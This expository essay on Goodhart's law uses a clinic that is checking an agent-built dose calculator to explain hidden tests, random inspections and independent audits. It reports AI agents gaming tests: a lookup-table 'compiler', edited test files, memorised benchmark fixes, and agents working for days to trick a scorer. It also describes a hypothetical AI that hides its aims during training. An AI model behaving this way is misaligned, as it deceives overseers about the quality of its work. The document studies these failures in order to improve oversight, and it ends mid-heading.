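Suppose a calculator passes all forty test cases but gives light patients with failing kidneys twice the correct dose. The same code could come from a producer who misread the dosing table, from one who noticed that no test case covered such patients and didn't bother to handle them, or from the drug's manufacturer leaving the high dose in to sell more of the drug.

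| Producer | What it is after | What it does when shown a failing case |
|---|---|---|
| Mistaken | A correct dose for every patient | Looks for the fault in the formula |
| Score-seeking | Forty out of forty | Makes whatever change gets the case to pass |
| Serving another aim | Acceptance, in order to sell more of the drug | Repairs whatever threatens acceptance and protects the rest |

When a producer is merely mistaken, no adversary is involved, and the failure is regressional, extremal or causal. Cobra effects involve a producer that seeks a high score. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) compare such behaviour to a student copying another's homework to get a good mark. They define specification gaming as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification without achieving the intended outcome. Because this definition refers only to the result, it would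 also cover a producer who did this by accident.

A producer that serves another aim seeks a high score only as a means to that aim. It might write a better calculator than the mistaken producer would, if that were the surest way to be accepted. Garrabrant's extreme example is an AI system that pursues its own ends once it has the power to take over. In training, where it lacks that power, it does what people want in every case, so its measured behaviour there could be faultless.

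Gao and colleagues did not expect adversarial effects in their 2022 experiments because their models were too weak to carry out adversarial strategies. They warned that their formulas might stop working once models could. Later work has observed deliberate gaming. For example, *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) reports that models exploited gaps in regulations without being instructed to, because doing so maximised their reward. These models resemble the score-seeking producer more than one with a hidden aim.

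### Hard cases

A program that has memorised the test cases can be an example of several kinds of Goodhart failure, depending on how it came about, even if the code is identical. If it happened to be in a large pool and was selected for its score, the failure is extremal. If the manager asked for the failing cases to be fixed one by one, the failure is causal, through the intermediary. If a reward for passing led the agent to store the answers, the failure is a normal cobra effect that uses the same intermediary.

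Exam technique is harder to classify because it depends on what the school wants. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a teacher who trains general test-taking skills before pupils sit two related tests. The skills are a shared cause of both scores, so the scores rise together and then correlate less. But suppose the goal is knowledge of history and the measure is the history exam. Learning to eliminate wrong answers in a multiple-choice paper raises the mark without teaching any history, so it is a separate cause of the measure. If the school pays teachers by exam results, this is a cobra effect. Learning to read a question carefully probably helps with history too, so drilling may improve pupils' history as well as inflate their marks.

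A producer who edits the tests usually commits metric manipulation. For example, an agent might replace the pharmacist's expected doses with whatever its own calculator returns. But if the agent corrects an arithmetic mistake in one of the pharmacist's doses, the score also rises without any change to the calculator, and it becomes a better measure. The file history would show a changed number either way, so someone who knows the right dose would have to judge whether the edit was a correction.

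Specialists also disagree about such cases. In *Classifying specification problems as variants of Goodhart's Law*, Krakovna and Kumar (2019) treat specification gaming as extremal. Their example is a boat-racing game in which the agent scores highest by going in circles and hitting the same reward blocks repeatedly instead of following the track. They count tampering as causal and draw it as U* → U ← W, where U* is the true objective, U is the proxy, and W is something else that affects the proxy. In one test environment, for example, an agent that should deliver diamonds can change the reward function so that rocks count as well. By their scheme, stored answers could be extremal even when an agent wrote them for a reward, since the agent has found a higher-scoring strategy the designer never had in mind.

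Gao and colleagues define the distinction differently again, treating causal Goodhart as a generalisation of regressional Goodhart. In their example, informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so a reward model learns to favour length, and optimising against it then yields longer answers that are no better. Garrabrant's test suggests that this result depends on the method of optimisation. Training can make a model pad its answers, but picking the longest of n finished answers should still favour informative ones if some are long because they are informative.

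These disagreements matter less than they seem to for a clinic choosing a check, because the labels combine how the score diverged from the goal with why the producer acted as it did. To catch a fault before first use, the manager mainly needs to know how the score diverged. Testing with a new patient can expose stored answers whether the agent was careless or deceptive. If the agent can rewrite the test file, adding cases to that file doesn't help, and the manager has to keep the tests where the agent cannot change them.

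*A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) goes further and defines reward hacking as a property of the evaluator, not of the agents. It reports that earlier work agrees that the gap between proxy and quality does not depend on the optimiser's intent. This definition is useful for finding faults in a test, but it leaves out what happens after the test improves. A producer who was merely mistaken has no reason to look for another gap after learning of a fault. A score-seeking producer will look for one, and a producer with another aim may already be pursuing it through something the test does not cover. A hospital group that expects to order fifty programs should therefore consider producers' motives as well as the test's faults.

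### Is "adversarial" one category?

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the adversarial category is extremely broad compared with the others, and proposes dividing it by how an agent's incentives are misspecified. The highest reward may be in the wrong place, or it may be in the right place but with the wrong incentives on the way there. An example of the second is a tax of 10% on incomes up to $50,000 and 15% on the whole of any higher income. Someone who earns $50,000 keeps $45,000, but after a $1,000 raise keeps only $43,350. The paper also considers a group for corrupted information, in which deceiving the principal is easier than achieving the goal. It leaves open whether this group should include executives who inflated earnings statements because their bonuses depended on them.

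*Multiparty Dynamics*, Manheim's earlier attempt at a finer division, lists five ways in which several agents can make a measure fail, some of which can happen without malice. In *accidental steering*, agents jointly push a system somewhere that at least one of them did not anticipate. Two simple pricing programs on Amazon, each reacting to the other, once raised the price of an ordinary biology book to tens of millions of dollars. *Coordination failure* occurs when agents with compatible goals clash, for instance by wasting money in a contest over a shared resource. The supplier's filtered catalogue is an example of *adversarial optimisation*. *Input spoofing and filtering* means feeding the checker false evidence or hiding true evidence, as when a seller posts fake reviews or discourages unhappy customers from writing any. In *goal co-option*, an opponent controls the system that the victim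 relies on, as an agent does when it can rewrite the clinic's test file.

Another objection in the comments is that regressional and extremal Goodhart, and perhaps causal Goodhart, have statistical definitions, while adversarial Goodhart is defined by the presence of an agent. Mixing the two kinds of definition makes it hard to show that the categories don't overlap or that they cover everything. The author later accepted this as probably the best anyone can do. The categories do overlap. Krakovna and Kumar are unsure where adversarial effects fit in their scheme, because an adversary can exploit any difference between proxy and goal. Replying to the comments, Manheim similarly concedes that every multi-agent failure is also a single-agent failure, caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination.

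The agent can also be something the checker's own search finds, rather than an outside person or company. Demski and Garrabrant argue that any sufficiently rich space of candidates will contain some that carry out adversarial strategies. A manager who searched an enormous space of programs could find one that behaves like a dishonest supplier, though nobody intended it to.

A rival typology avoids the mixed definitions by describing every failure as a mistake about a causal diagram. Mateusz (2025), in *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*, sorts the mistakes by what the decision-maker got wrong:

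- Structure: which things affect which. Drug developers targeted the plaques found in Alzheimer's disease, but the plaques may be only a symptom.
- Function: the form of a relationship. Doctors advised parents to keep small children away from allergens, which turned out to have the opposite of the desired effect.
- Randomness: how chance behaves. Planners who assume that very severe accidents are rarer than they are will prepare too little for them.

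Each mistake can arise in three ways: the diagram was wrong from the start, it became wrong because the world changed before anyone used it, or the decision-maker's own action made it wrong. In this scheme, causal Goodhart is an error of structure, and extremal Goodhart is a special case of an error of function. Regressional Goodhart occurs when an intervention affects the measure directly as well as through the target. Adversarial Goodhart is a special case of the environment changing after the decision-maker learned about it.

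The scheme is tidier, and it suits a manager who wants to know which belief about the calculator was wrong. But it groups a supplier that filters its catalogue with a new clinical guideline that makes the pharmacist's forty answers outdated. The manager can deal with the guideline by updating the answers once, but a supplier that learns the new answers can filter its catalogue again.

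## Hidden tests

A supplier can filter its catalogue against the pharmacist's answers only if it knows which patients the clinic will test, and an agent can store only the answers it has seen, so the clinic can hold some cases back. Suppose the pharmacist works out sixty cases, gives the agent forty as before, and keeps the other twenty hidden until the calculator is finished.

### A second measure with its own errors

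The twenty hidden cases are a second measure of the same goal. They are no more accurate than the first, because they can also happen to suit one program better than another. But the manager did not pick the winner by its results on them, and the agent could not optimize for them.

In the best-of-100 example, if the errors of the two tests are independent, the winner averages 1.77 on the hidden test, which matches its average true quality, compared with 3.55 on the visible test. A single hidden score typically differs from this average by about 1.2 points, so the manager should combine the two scores instead of trusting the hidden one alone. With the variances in this example, the winner's expected quality is a third of the sum of its two scores. A winner that scored 3.55 on the visible test and 3.00 on the hidden test has an expected quality of 2.18, and the hidden score raises its chance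 of meeting the safety threshold of 2 from 37% to about 62%.

In practice the errors are rarely independent. If one pharmacist wrote all sixty cases and seldom thinks of very light patients, a program that gets such patients wrong will escape both tests. Let ρ be the correlation between the two errors. The visible score has a variance of 2. Its covariance with the hidden score is 1 + ρ, where the 1 comes from quality and the ρ from the shared error. The winner's hidden score therefore averages 3.55 × (1 + ρ)/2:

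| Correlation between the errors | Winner's average hidden score | Winner's average quality |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 0.25 | 2.22 | 1.77 |
| 0.5 | 2.66 | 1.77 |
| 0.75 | 3.10 | 1.77 |
| 1 | 3.55 | 1.77 |

At a correlation of 0.5, the hidden test still overstates the winner's quality by 0.89, enough to lift it over the threshold. The manager cannot detect this from the scores, because two tests may agree closely either because both track quality well or because both miss the same flaws.

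The number of hidden cases matters too. In the calculator example, the agent patched three failing cases and left a formula that was wrong for about 7.5% of patients. Twenty new cases, drawn at random from all possible patients, would expose this fault 79% of the time. They would expose a fault that affects 1% of patients only 18% of the time, and raising that to 95% would take about 300 cases. A program that stores the answers to the visible cases and guesses for all other patients is much easier to catch, and two or three new patients are usually enough.

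### SpecBench: hidden tests that combine features

In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build thirty programs from written specifications. The programs range from a parser for a common data format, at about 1,500 lines of code, to the core of an operating system, at about 110,000. For each program, the agent could see and run an average of 59 tests, each checking one feature on its own. An average of 93 hidden tests checked those features in combination. For a database, the visible tests check separately whether it can join two tables, group rows and filter the groups, while a hidden test may do all three in one query. The hidden tests are fair because the specification tells the agent that users will combine features, and a reference program passes both sets.

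Every model scored close to full marks on the visible tests, but hidden scores varied widely. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, scored 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden tests than on the visible ones with each of three search methods directing its work. Stronger models had smaller gaps, but every model had one. Giving the agents more rounds of work did not reliably narrow the gaps, and the worst ones often grew.

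Gaps also grew with the size of the program. Zhao and colleagues found that the 90th-percentile gap, which only the worst tenth of runs exceed, rises by about 27 points (28 in their abstract) for every tenfold increase in lines of code. That is a rise of about 50 points from the smallest program to the largest. Size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21). Still, the largest gap for any program under 10,000 lines was 21 points, while for programs over 25,000 lines it reached 100.

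The most striking failure involved a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run. OpenAI's agent Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the results in a 2,900-line table, and wrote a "compiler" that looked up the answers. This program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search method, AIDE, chose by visible score, so it kept the table. A checker comparing the two on the hidden tests would have chosen the real compiler.

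Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, an agent wrote a separate piece of code for each feature and never made the pieces share the information they needed. One database built this way passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones.

Zhao and colleagues call any gap between visible and hidden test scores reward hacking, but their own case study shows that this is too broad. They ran their hidden tests on a 186,000-line compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision. It had passed all of the more than 900 programs in the different suite its developers used. On SpecBench it passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. Nearly all the failures were invalid programs that it should have rejected, such as one that gives three numbers to a function that takes two. The developers' suite had contained only valid programs, which looks like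 an ordinary oversight, and nobody had tuned the compiler to SpecBench's visible tests.

All four authors work for Weco AI, a company that builds coding agents, and three of them helped write AIDE. They therefore have a stake in the findings, although the lookup table does not make their own product look good.

### EvilGenie: hidden tests from the same pool

Hidden tests look much less useful in *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026; first released in 2025). Gabor and colleagues took 154 hard problems from a collection of programming contests. For each problem, they removed a random 30% of the test cases, up to ten, and gave the agent the rest in a file it could read and edit. They did not tell the agents that other cases existed. Human reviewers then examined every solution that any automatic detector had flagged.

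The tests were fair on 145 of the problems. On those problems, the three commercial agents together produced nine solutions that passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one. Four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case, two were reward hacks, and three were heuristic shortcuts. A shortcut might compute the answer for small inputs and return zero for all large ones, because zero is usually right. Three more shortcuts, all from Claude Code, passed both the visible and hidden tests.

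The hidden tests did catch the crudest cheating. On the fair problems, no wrong solution with stored answers or altered tests passed both sets of tests. Gabor and colleagues therefore suggest hidden tests as a first filter that takes little compute, but they found that a language model that read the problem and the finished code did better. On the fair problems, GPT-5 in this role raised one false alarm and, as far as the reviewers know, missed nothing. Two older models made no errors on these problems.

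The evidence for these judges is thin. It rests on twelve confirmed cases among 308 solutions, and some misses may have gone unnoticed because the reviewers could not read every solution that no detector had flagged. Gabor and colleagues also expect contest problems to be easier to judge than large programs, and they cite a study in which judges did substantially worse on real software repositories. A judge that reads the code is also no longer judging by results. It uses a skill the clinic manager lacks, so the manager has to trust its verdict.

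### Why the results differ

The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because they drew their hidden tests differently. Hidden tests drawn at random from the same pool as the visible ones share all the pool's weaknesses. If zero is the right answer for most of the large inputs in the pool, it will be right for most of the hidden ones too, and the errors of the visible and hidden tests will be strongly correlated. Such hidden tests catch a program fitted to particular cases, like a table of stored answers, but tend to miss one fitted to the kind of case that the pool contains. SpecBench's hidden tests covered a kind of case that the specification called for and the visible tests left out.

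Other factors probably also contribute. A contest solution is short, so it has fewer parts that can fail to work together. The agents in EvilGenie also rarely cheated on fair problems, so there was little cheating for hidden tests to detect.

An earlier study by the SpecBench team, reprinted with the paper, gives mixed evidence on whether hidden tests find more when they resemble real use. In one experiment, agents tuned programs for tasks such as scheduling and packing on a few visible instances, and the hidden test was a full set of instances. In 46.8% of cases, the visible score improved and the hidden one did not. In the other experiment, agents sped up small pieces of standalone code, and the hidden test was the speed of a whole training run that used them. This hidden test was closer to real use, and the figure was higher, at 73.8%. But the average gap between visible and hidden improvement,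 relative to starting performance, was larger in the first experiment for all three models. The tasks were also too different for a strict comparison.

The clinic could follow EvilGenie's design by holding back a random third of the pharmacist's sixty cases. Under SpecBench's design, the pharmacist would write visible cases that vary weight, age and kidney function one at a time, and hidden cases that combine all three in patients who are light and old and have failing kidneys. A calculator that makes each correction properly but combines them wrongly would pass the visible cases and fail the hidden ones.

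Zhao and colleagues tried showing the agent those combined cases from the start, with the hidden set unchanged. On one database task the gap fell from 35 points to 9, since the agent now had a reason to make the features work together. On the compiler task the gap rose by 25 points, and on several others it hardly moved. Better visible tests can improve the work, but the checker still needs hidden tests to find out whether they did.

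### A gap does not prove gaming

When a calculator passes forty visible cases and fails three hidden ones, the manager may suspect a trick. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) explains when that suspicion is justified. In its number game, a language model has to combine given numbers to reach a target, for example 57 from 6, 83, 96 and 10. The model receives one file for its answer and another containing the test, and it can edit both. The original test checks everything the rules require, so a wrong answer can pass only if the model has tampered with a file, either by making the test always return "true" or by changing the target to a number it can reach.

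Most tests are less complete than that. For ordinary programming problems, Khalifa and colleagues showed the models up to three test cases and hid the rest. They warn that passing the visible cases and failing the hidden ones "is not, by itself, evidence of reward hacking". One program had to add up how long a poison lasts after several attacks. It failed when attacks overlapped, which none of the visible cases tested. Another program returned the expected answer for each of the two lists in its visible tests and zero for any other list. The first program made an honest mistake and the second gamed the tests, but a checker who saw only the two pass rates could not tell them apart.

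To separate them, Khalifa and colleagues had another language model read the code. Its verdicts agreed moderately to substantially with human ones, with a kappa between 0.60 and 0.81 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). In EvilGenie, four of the nine suspicious solutions to fair problems were honest, so a manager who treated every such failure as fraud would have been wrong almost half the time. The calculator is unfit for use either way, but the distinction matters when the manager decides whether to deal with the same producer again.

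Countdown-Code also shows that a developer can use a hidden check to prevent gaming. Khalifa and colleagues collected 15,599 worked solutions from a stronger model, all of which had passed the visible test, although about 1.2% had cheated. They trained smaller models on the whole collection and then rewarded them for passing the visible test, and one model ended up cheating on 96% of problems. When they first used the exact check, which the models never saw, to remove the cheating examples, the same training left cheating close to zero. An exact check is easy to write for arithmetic, but few developers have one for the work they want done.

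### How secrecy wears out

A secret metric tends to become known as it is used. Manheim observes that people can gradually infer what they are rewarded for, and that managers who are judged on the results may reveal the metric. He thinks a secret metric works best if the checker uses it once and then changes it, as schools do when they write new tests each year. Even then, pupils who know what sort of question to expect have an advantage.

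**Reported scores.** Reported scores can leak a great deal about a hidden test. Suppose the test consists of 100 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a given patient may take the drug, and the clinic tells the agent how each program scored. The agent submits 101 programs that answer by arbitrary rules and are no more accurate than a coin flip. Some score a little above 50 and some a little below. The agent reverses the answers of every program that scored below 50, then builds a final program that gives the majority answer of the 101 to each question. The final program gets about 79 of the 100 hidden questions right, but it is still no better than a coin flip for any other patient.

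*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) describes a way to reuse hidden data more safely. Its algorithm, Thresholdout, compares each program's average score on the visible data with its average on the hidden data. If the two are close, it returns the visible score, which the analyst already knew. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the hidden score with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, the algorithm stops returning scores.

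Differential privacy provides the protection by limiting how much any single hidden case can influence what the analyst sees. Changing one case multiplies the probability of any answer by at most e^ε, and for Thresholdout ε = 2B/(σn), where B is the budget, σ the amount of noise and n the number of hidden cases. With twenty cases and a budget of 1, keeping ε down to 0.1 takes a σ of 1, so the noise would be about as large as the whole scale from 0 to 1. With 10,000 cases, a σ of 0.002 is enough. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) adds that the amount of data needed grows with the square root of the number of questions, so four times as many questions need about twice as many cases. It also shows that no efficient general method can do much better. Thresholdout suits a large online competition, but the clinic would do better to use its twenty cases once.

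Reporting only "pass" or "fail" reveals less about the hidden test, but repeated attempts still weaken it. A calculator that is wrong for one patient in twenty has a 36% chance of passing twenty random cases. If the manager tries three such calculators, each with a different fault, the chance that at least one passes is 74%. The manager is then selecting on the hidden test, so its score overstates how good the chosen calculator is, just as the visible test's score did.

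A hidden test may already be in a language model's training data. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real faults in open-source software, which a model has to repair without access to the tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit in which OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three leading models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. For some tasks, each model could reproduce the original repair or specific details of the problem. In one task, the tests required a setting called "edit_only" that the description did not mention. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled the setting from the software's release notes.

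The audit also found that many of the hidden tests were bad. Experienced engineers examined 138 problems that an OpenAI model had not solved consistently, and judged 59.4% of them materially flawed. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required a specific detail, such as a function name, and so rejected repairs that worked. In 18.8%, they checked for features that the description had not asked for. The share of flawed problems in the full set is probably lower, because the audit covered problems that models tended to fail, but even if all the others were sound, the flawed ones would make up 16% of the 500. A producer who could see such a test would complain about it, but hiding the tests prevents this. Flawed tests and memorization also make each other worse, because a model that remembers the original repair can pass an unfair test that a model without that memory fails.

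**Access to the scorer.** METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that OpenAI agents in a hacking evaluation spent days working together on ways to trick the scorer into accepting cheats, according to a summary by its co-author Greenblatt (2026).

### An exam with no prize attached

Between 1992 and 1994, fourth-grade reading scores in Kentucky rose sharply on the state test, KIRIS, but fell slightly on the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a federal exam of similar skills. Researchers call a second exam used to check gains on the first an audit test. RAND's *The Validity of Gains in Scores*, by Daniel Koretz and Sheila Barron, examined whether Kentucky's pupils had learned more or whether the state scores were inflated.

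Schools had strong reasons to raise the state score. Education Week (1998) reported that teachers could earn bonuses totaling millions of dollars statewide, while schools that fell short could face outside intervention. The national exam tests only a sample of pupils and gives no results for individual schools, so no school gained anything by preparing for it.

The comparison is not conclusive, because Kentucky pupils could have made real progress on material that only the state test covered. But teachers' own accounts support the idea that the gains were inflated. In a survey reported in *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (Koretz, Barron and colleagues, 1996), teachers said they had changed their teaching broadly as well as drilling for the test. They credited the first gains much more to test preparation and familiarity than to improved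 knowledge or skill.

Although the national exam wasn't secret, it worked as an audit because nobody had much to gain by distorting it, which is also why people in Campbell's Chicago trusted the census. If Kentucky had started paying bonuses for scores on the national exam, schools would have started preparing for it too. A clinic can avoid this by keeping the hidden score out of the agent's reward and feedback.

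### Verdicts for the four variants

Hidden tests work best against regressional Goodhart. They correct the inflated estimate of the winner's quality even when nobody knows how large the errors are, as long as the two tests' errors are independent and the manager has not used the hidden score to choose the winner. They do not help the manager pick a better program.

How well a hidden test resists extremal Goodhart depends on which cases it includes and what it measures. A lookup table fails on almost any new patient. But the calculator that won by showing the most warnings would win again if the hidden test also counted warnings, because even on new cases, a high warning count stops tracking the goal. The hidden test has to measure something closer to the goal, such as whether nurses catch a wrong entry.

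Hidden tests can detect most causal failures. An agent that adds a line of code for each failing case, or changes the expected answers in the test file, raises the visible score but not the hidden one. Hidden tests miss actions that raise both scores without improving what the tests are meant to measure. For example, a teacher who drills pupils in eliminating wrong answers improves their marks on any multiple-choice paper, even one nobody has seen.

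In adversarial Goodhart, whether a hidden test works depends on what the producer wants. If the producer only wants the score and stores the answers, a hidden test will expose it. The drug supplier of the previous section is harder to catch. It had filtered its catalogue so that every program that was lucky on the known cases also rounded doses up. If the manager ignores the known cases and chooses by hidden ones, a lucky score is no longer correlated with rounding up, and only half of the accepted programs will do it. If the manager first demands a top score on the known cases and then runs the hidden ones, every accepted program will still round up. If the supplier makes its whole catalogue round up within the permitted tolerance, no dosing case with that tolerance will reveal it. *Goodhart Taxonomy* recommends secrecy against ordinary adversaries but describes it as unlikely to work against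 a superintelligent one.

A hidden test may also deter gaming. Manheim notes that people who know a secret metric exists have a reason to pursue whatever they think it rewards, which may be the real goal if they understand that goal. EvilGenie could not measure this effect because its agents did not know about the hidden test cases.

### Who can write the hidden cases

Whoever writes a hidden test needs to know what the right answers are and where the work is likely to go wrong in use. Neither requires the skill to produce the work. SpecBench used a database as its product, so writing its hidden tests required knowing which database features depend on each other. Writing them for a dose calculator requires knowing which patients are difficult to dose, and a pharmacist knows that better than most programmers.

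Ideally, someone other than the pharmacist who wrote the visible cases would write the hidden ones, because otherwise the same habits and dosing table will affect both sets. A pharmacist from another hospital, working from a different reference, would be less likely to repeat the same errors. Using records of real patients whose doses a specialist has confirmed would also reduce shared errors, since these records include combinations that nobody would think to invent.

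Gabor and colleagues suggest asking an advanced language model to write fuller sets of tests, but they have not tried it. If the model that wrote the calculator also wrote the hidden cases, it could misread a dosing rule the same way in both.

Experts also make mistakes in this work. Three engineers reviewed each candidate problem for SWE-bench Verified before OpenAI released it, but the released set still contained the flaws that the audit found. The clinic can guard against such mistakes by running the hidden cases on a calculator it already trusts, as Zhao and colleagues did with their reference programs, and asking the pharmacist about every mismatch. The manager can do the rest without expertise, by keeping the file where the agent cannot reach it, running it once, and ordering new cases for the next calculator.

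## Random inspection

A hidden test uses prepared cases. Once the staff are using the calculator, the pharmacist can also recalculate a few real doses each week, picked at random from the clinic's records. The clinic might do this to estimate how many doses are wrong, which takes many inspections but no penalty. It might instead want to make bad work unprofitable for the supplier, which may take only a few inspections but depends on a penalty that the supplier wants to avoid.

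### How many inspections it takes to find a fault

Suppose a fault affects a share p of all doses, and an inspector who looks at a faulty dose recognises the fault with probability d. One randomly chosen dose then exposes the fault with probability pd and fails to expose it with probability 1 − pd. If the inspections are independent, the chance that all n of them fail is (1 − pd)ⁿ, so the chance of finding the fault at least once is

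1 − (1 − pd)ⁿ

Setting this to 95% and solving for n gives the number of inspections the clinic needs:

| Share of doses with the fault | d = 1 | d = 0.5 | d = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 59 | 748 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 | 7,488 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 | 74,892 |

A pharmacist who recalculates each dose from the patient's details has a d close to 1. The last column might describe a manager who glances at the doses and notices only absurd ones.

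If inspectors find no faults, the *rule of three* gives a rough upper limit on how common the fault is. After n clean inspections with d = 1, the clinic can be 95% confident that the fault affects fewer than 3/n of all doses, because (1 − p)ⁿ falls to 5% when np is about 3. Three hundred clean inspections put the limit at 1%. If an inspector misses some faults, the limit is 3/(nd), so 300 clean inspections by a manager with d = 0.04 put it at 25%.

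Suppose the clinic gives a hundred doses a week and the pharmacist rechecks five. If a fault affects 1% of doses, the pharmacist would need 60 weeks to have a 95% chance of finding it. Because only one dose in twenty is checked, an average of twenty faulty doses will have gone out by the time the pharmacist catches the first. That average doesn't depend on how rare the fault is, since a rarer fault does the same harm over a longer time. To reduce it to five, the pharmacist would have to recheck a fifth of all doses.

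### Core samples from village roads

In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) used random samples to estimate how much money went missing from road projects in 608 Indonesian villages. Each village had funds to surface a dirt road, usually with sand, rocks and gravel. A local team bought the materials, hired workers and reported what it had spent. After construction, engineers dug ten holes at random points along each road and measured the layers. Together with the road's length and width, these measurements showed roughly how much material the road contained. Surveyors also asked suppliers about prices and villagers about wages. On average, about 24% of the reported spending was missing.

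Nobody told the villages about the engineering survey until the engineers arrived, so the builders had no chance to prepare for the holes. Even an honestly built road would seem short of material if the engineers simply compared what they dug up with the receipts, because some sand blows off the truck or stays behind in the hole. To find out how much loss was normal, Olken had four 60-metre test roads built from measured quantities. He warns that the 24% figure depends on this correction. Comparisons between villages depend on it much less, since normal losses affect all of them.

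### When cheating stops paying

Let g be what a producer gains by cheating, q the chance of an inspection, and F the penalty if the inspector recognises the cheating. The expected return from cheating is g − qdF, so cheating stops paying when

q > g/(dF)

Suppose a software supplier can save $10,000 (g) by leaving out part of the dosing formula, and would lose $200,000 (F) if the clinic found out. If the inspector recognises such a shortcut half the time (d = 0.5), the clinic has to inspect more than 10% of the supplier's programs to deter it. If d is 0.04, the clinic would have to inspect more than 125% of them, which is impossible. If it inspected every program, the supplier would still expect to gain $2,000 from each shortcut.

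A higher penalty can only partly make up for a low d. At an inspection rate of 10% and a d of 0.04, the penalty would have to exceed $2.5 million, which a small supplier may not have. When q is at its maximum of 1, the condition becomes d > g/F, so in this example the inspector has to recognise more than 5% of the shortcuts for any inspection rate to work.

More inspections make up for inattention but not for a lack of skill. If the supplier had used the same trick in fifty files and the inspector had an independent 4% chance of noticing it in each, the chance of noticing it at least once would be 87%. But a manager who cannot read code misses the trick in the fiftieth file for the same reason as in the first, so for a non-expert d is usually the limit that matters. Non-experts do better when they inspect something they can judge. The pharmacist may be unable to find a fault in the code but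 can recognise a wrong dose almost every time.

The formula also assumes that the supplier knows q, d and F. In practice, the supplier acts on what it believes about them.

### Auditing every road

Olken's experiment also tested deterrence. Before construction began, 283 of the villages learned that government auditors would certainly examine their project and read out the findings at an open village meeting. The others faced the usual audit chance of about 4%. Missing spending on the roads averaged 27.7% in the villages with the usual chance and 19.2% in those that expected an audit. The size of the effect depends on the statistical method and on whether the estimate includes smaller works such as culverts, but Olken puts the fall at about eight percentage points.

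The threat of an audit seems to have caused this fall. Some villages had an audit during construction as well as afterwards, but they did not differ significantly from villages where the auditors came only after the engineers had taken their measurements.

Since q was 1 in the audited villages, the condition for deterrence was dF > g. Almost a fifth of the spending was still missing, so for many officials dF must have been too small. The auditors reported at least one problem in 90% of villages, but most of the problems were breaches of procedure. In half the villages the daily expenditure ledger did not follow the rules, and in 17% receipts were insufficient. Such findings look suspicious but do not prove theft, and prosecutions of village officials were rare. Some village heads faced re-election within two years and so had more to lose from a public finding. Olken's estimates suggest that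 an audit would cut missing spending in their villages to about 6%. Since he could not assign election dates at random, this is weaker evidence than the main result.

The auditors did not look at who got jobs on the roads. In villages guaranteed an audit, relatives of the project head were 14 percentage points more likely to have paid work on the project than in villages without that guarantee. Only 30% of all households in the survey had any such work. Olken suggests that officials may have replaced one kind of corruption with another that the auditors did not check. He calls the evidence suggestive, because officials might also have hired relatives to get better work.

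Olken also tried having villagers do the inspecting. Sending out hundreds of invitations raised attendance by about 40% at the meetings where officials accounted for the money, but overall missing spending hardly changed. Missing wages fell by 14 to 22 percentage points, while missing materials did not fall. Olken thinks incentives explain this better than information does, because workers came to defend their own pay and nobody had a comparable personal stake in the materials.

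Low d may also have contributed. Officials overstated quantities, not prices, and the villagers' suspicions of corruption did not track missing quantities. The finished road was visible to everyone, but engineers had to take core samples to work out how much rock it contained.

### Who pays the inspector

Inspection also depends on inspectors reporting the faults they recognise. In the Indian state of Gujarat, heavily polluting plants had to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm that they chose and paid. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) compared these auditors' readings with *backchecks*, unannounced repeat measurements by independent engineering colleges. The auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles from boiler chimneys, but the backchecks found that 59% did.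 The auditors placed 73% of plants just under the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, while the backchecks found 19% in that range.

Lack of skill does not explain this, because the rules required audit teams to have degrees in engineering, chemistry and biology. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a full set of measurements would have cost most of them far more. This suggests that auditors often did not take all the readings.

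The researchers put about half of the experiment's 473 plants under a new system. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central fund. The colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeats. False reports of compliance fell by about 80%, and the plants' pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, which makes sense because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit.

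Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and they also reported more pollution at the plants where their income didn't depend on pleasing the plant than at the others. Duflo and colleagues introduced all the changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. They expect the changes to depend on one another. For example, auditors with higher pay could still take bribes if there were no backchecks, and backchecks would do little if plants could still reward a lenient auditor with more work.

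The new system did not end false reporting either. Auditors still reported 39% of the plants in the new system as just under the particle limit, compared with 14% in the backchecks. Plants also knew in advance when the auditor would come, so they could run their pollution controls harder that day.

A clinic that hires an engineer to inspect code could copy much of this even if none of its staff can read code. The manager would choose the engineer, pay a fixed fee regardless of the verdict, and have a second engineer repeat a random fifth of the inspections. If the supplier chooses and pays the engineer, a clean report may be very weak evidence that the code is sound.

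### Volkswagen's predictable test

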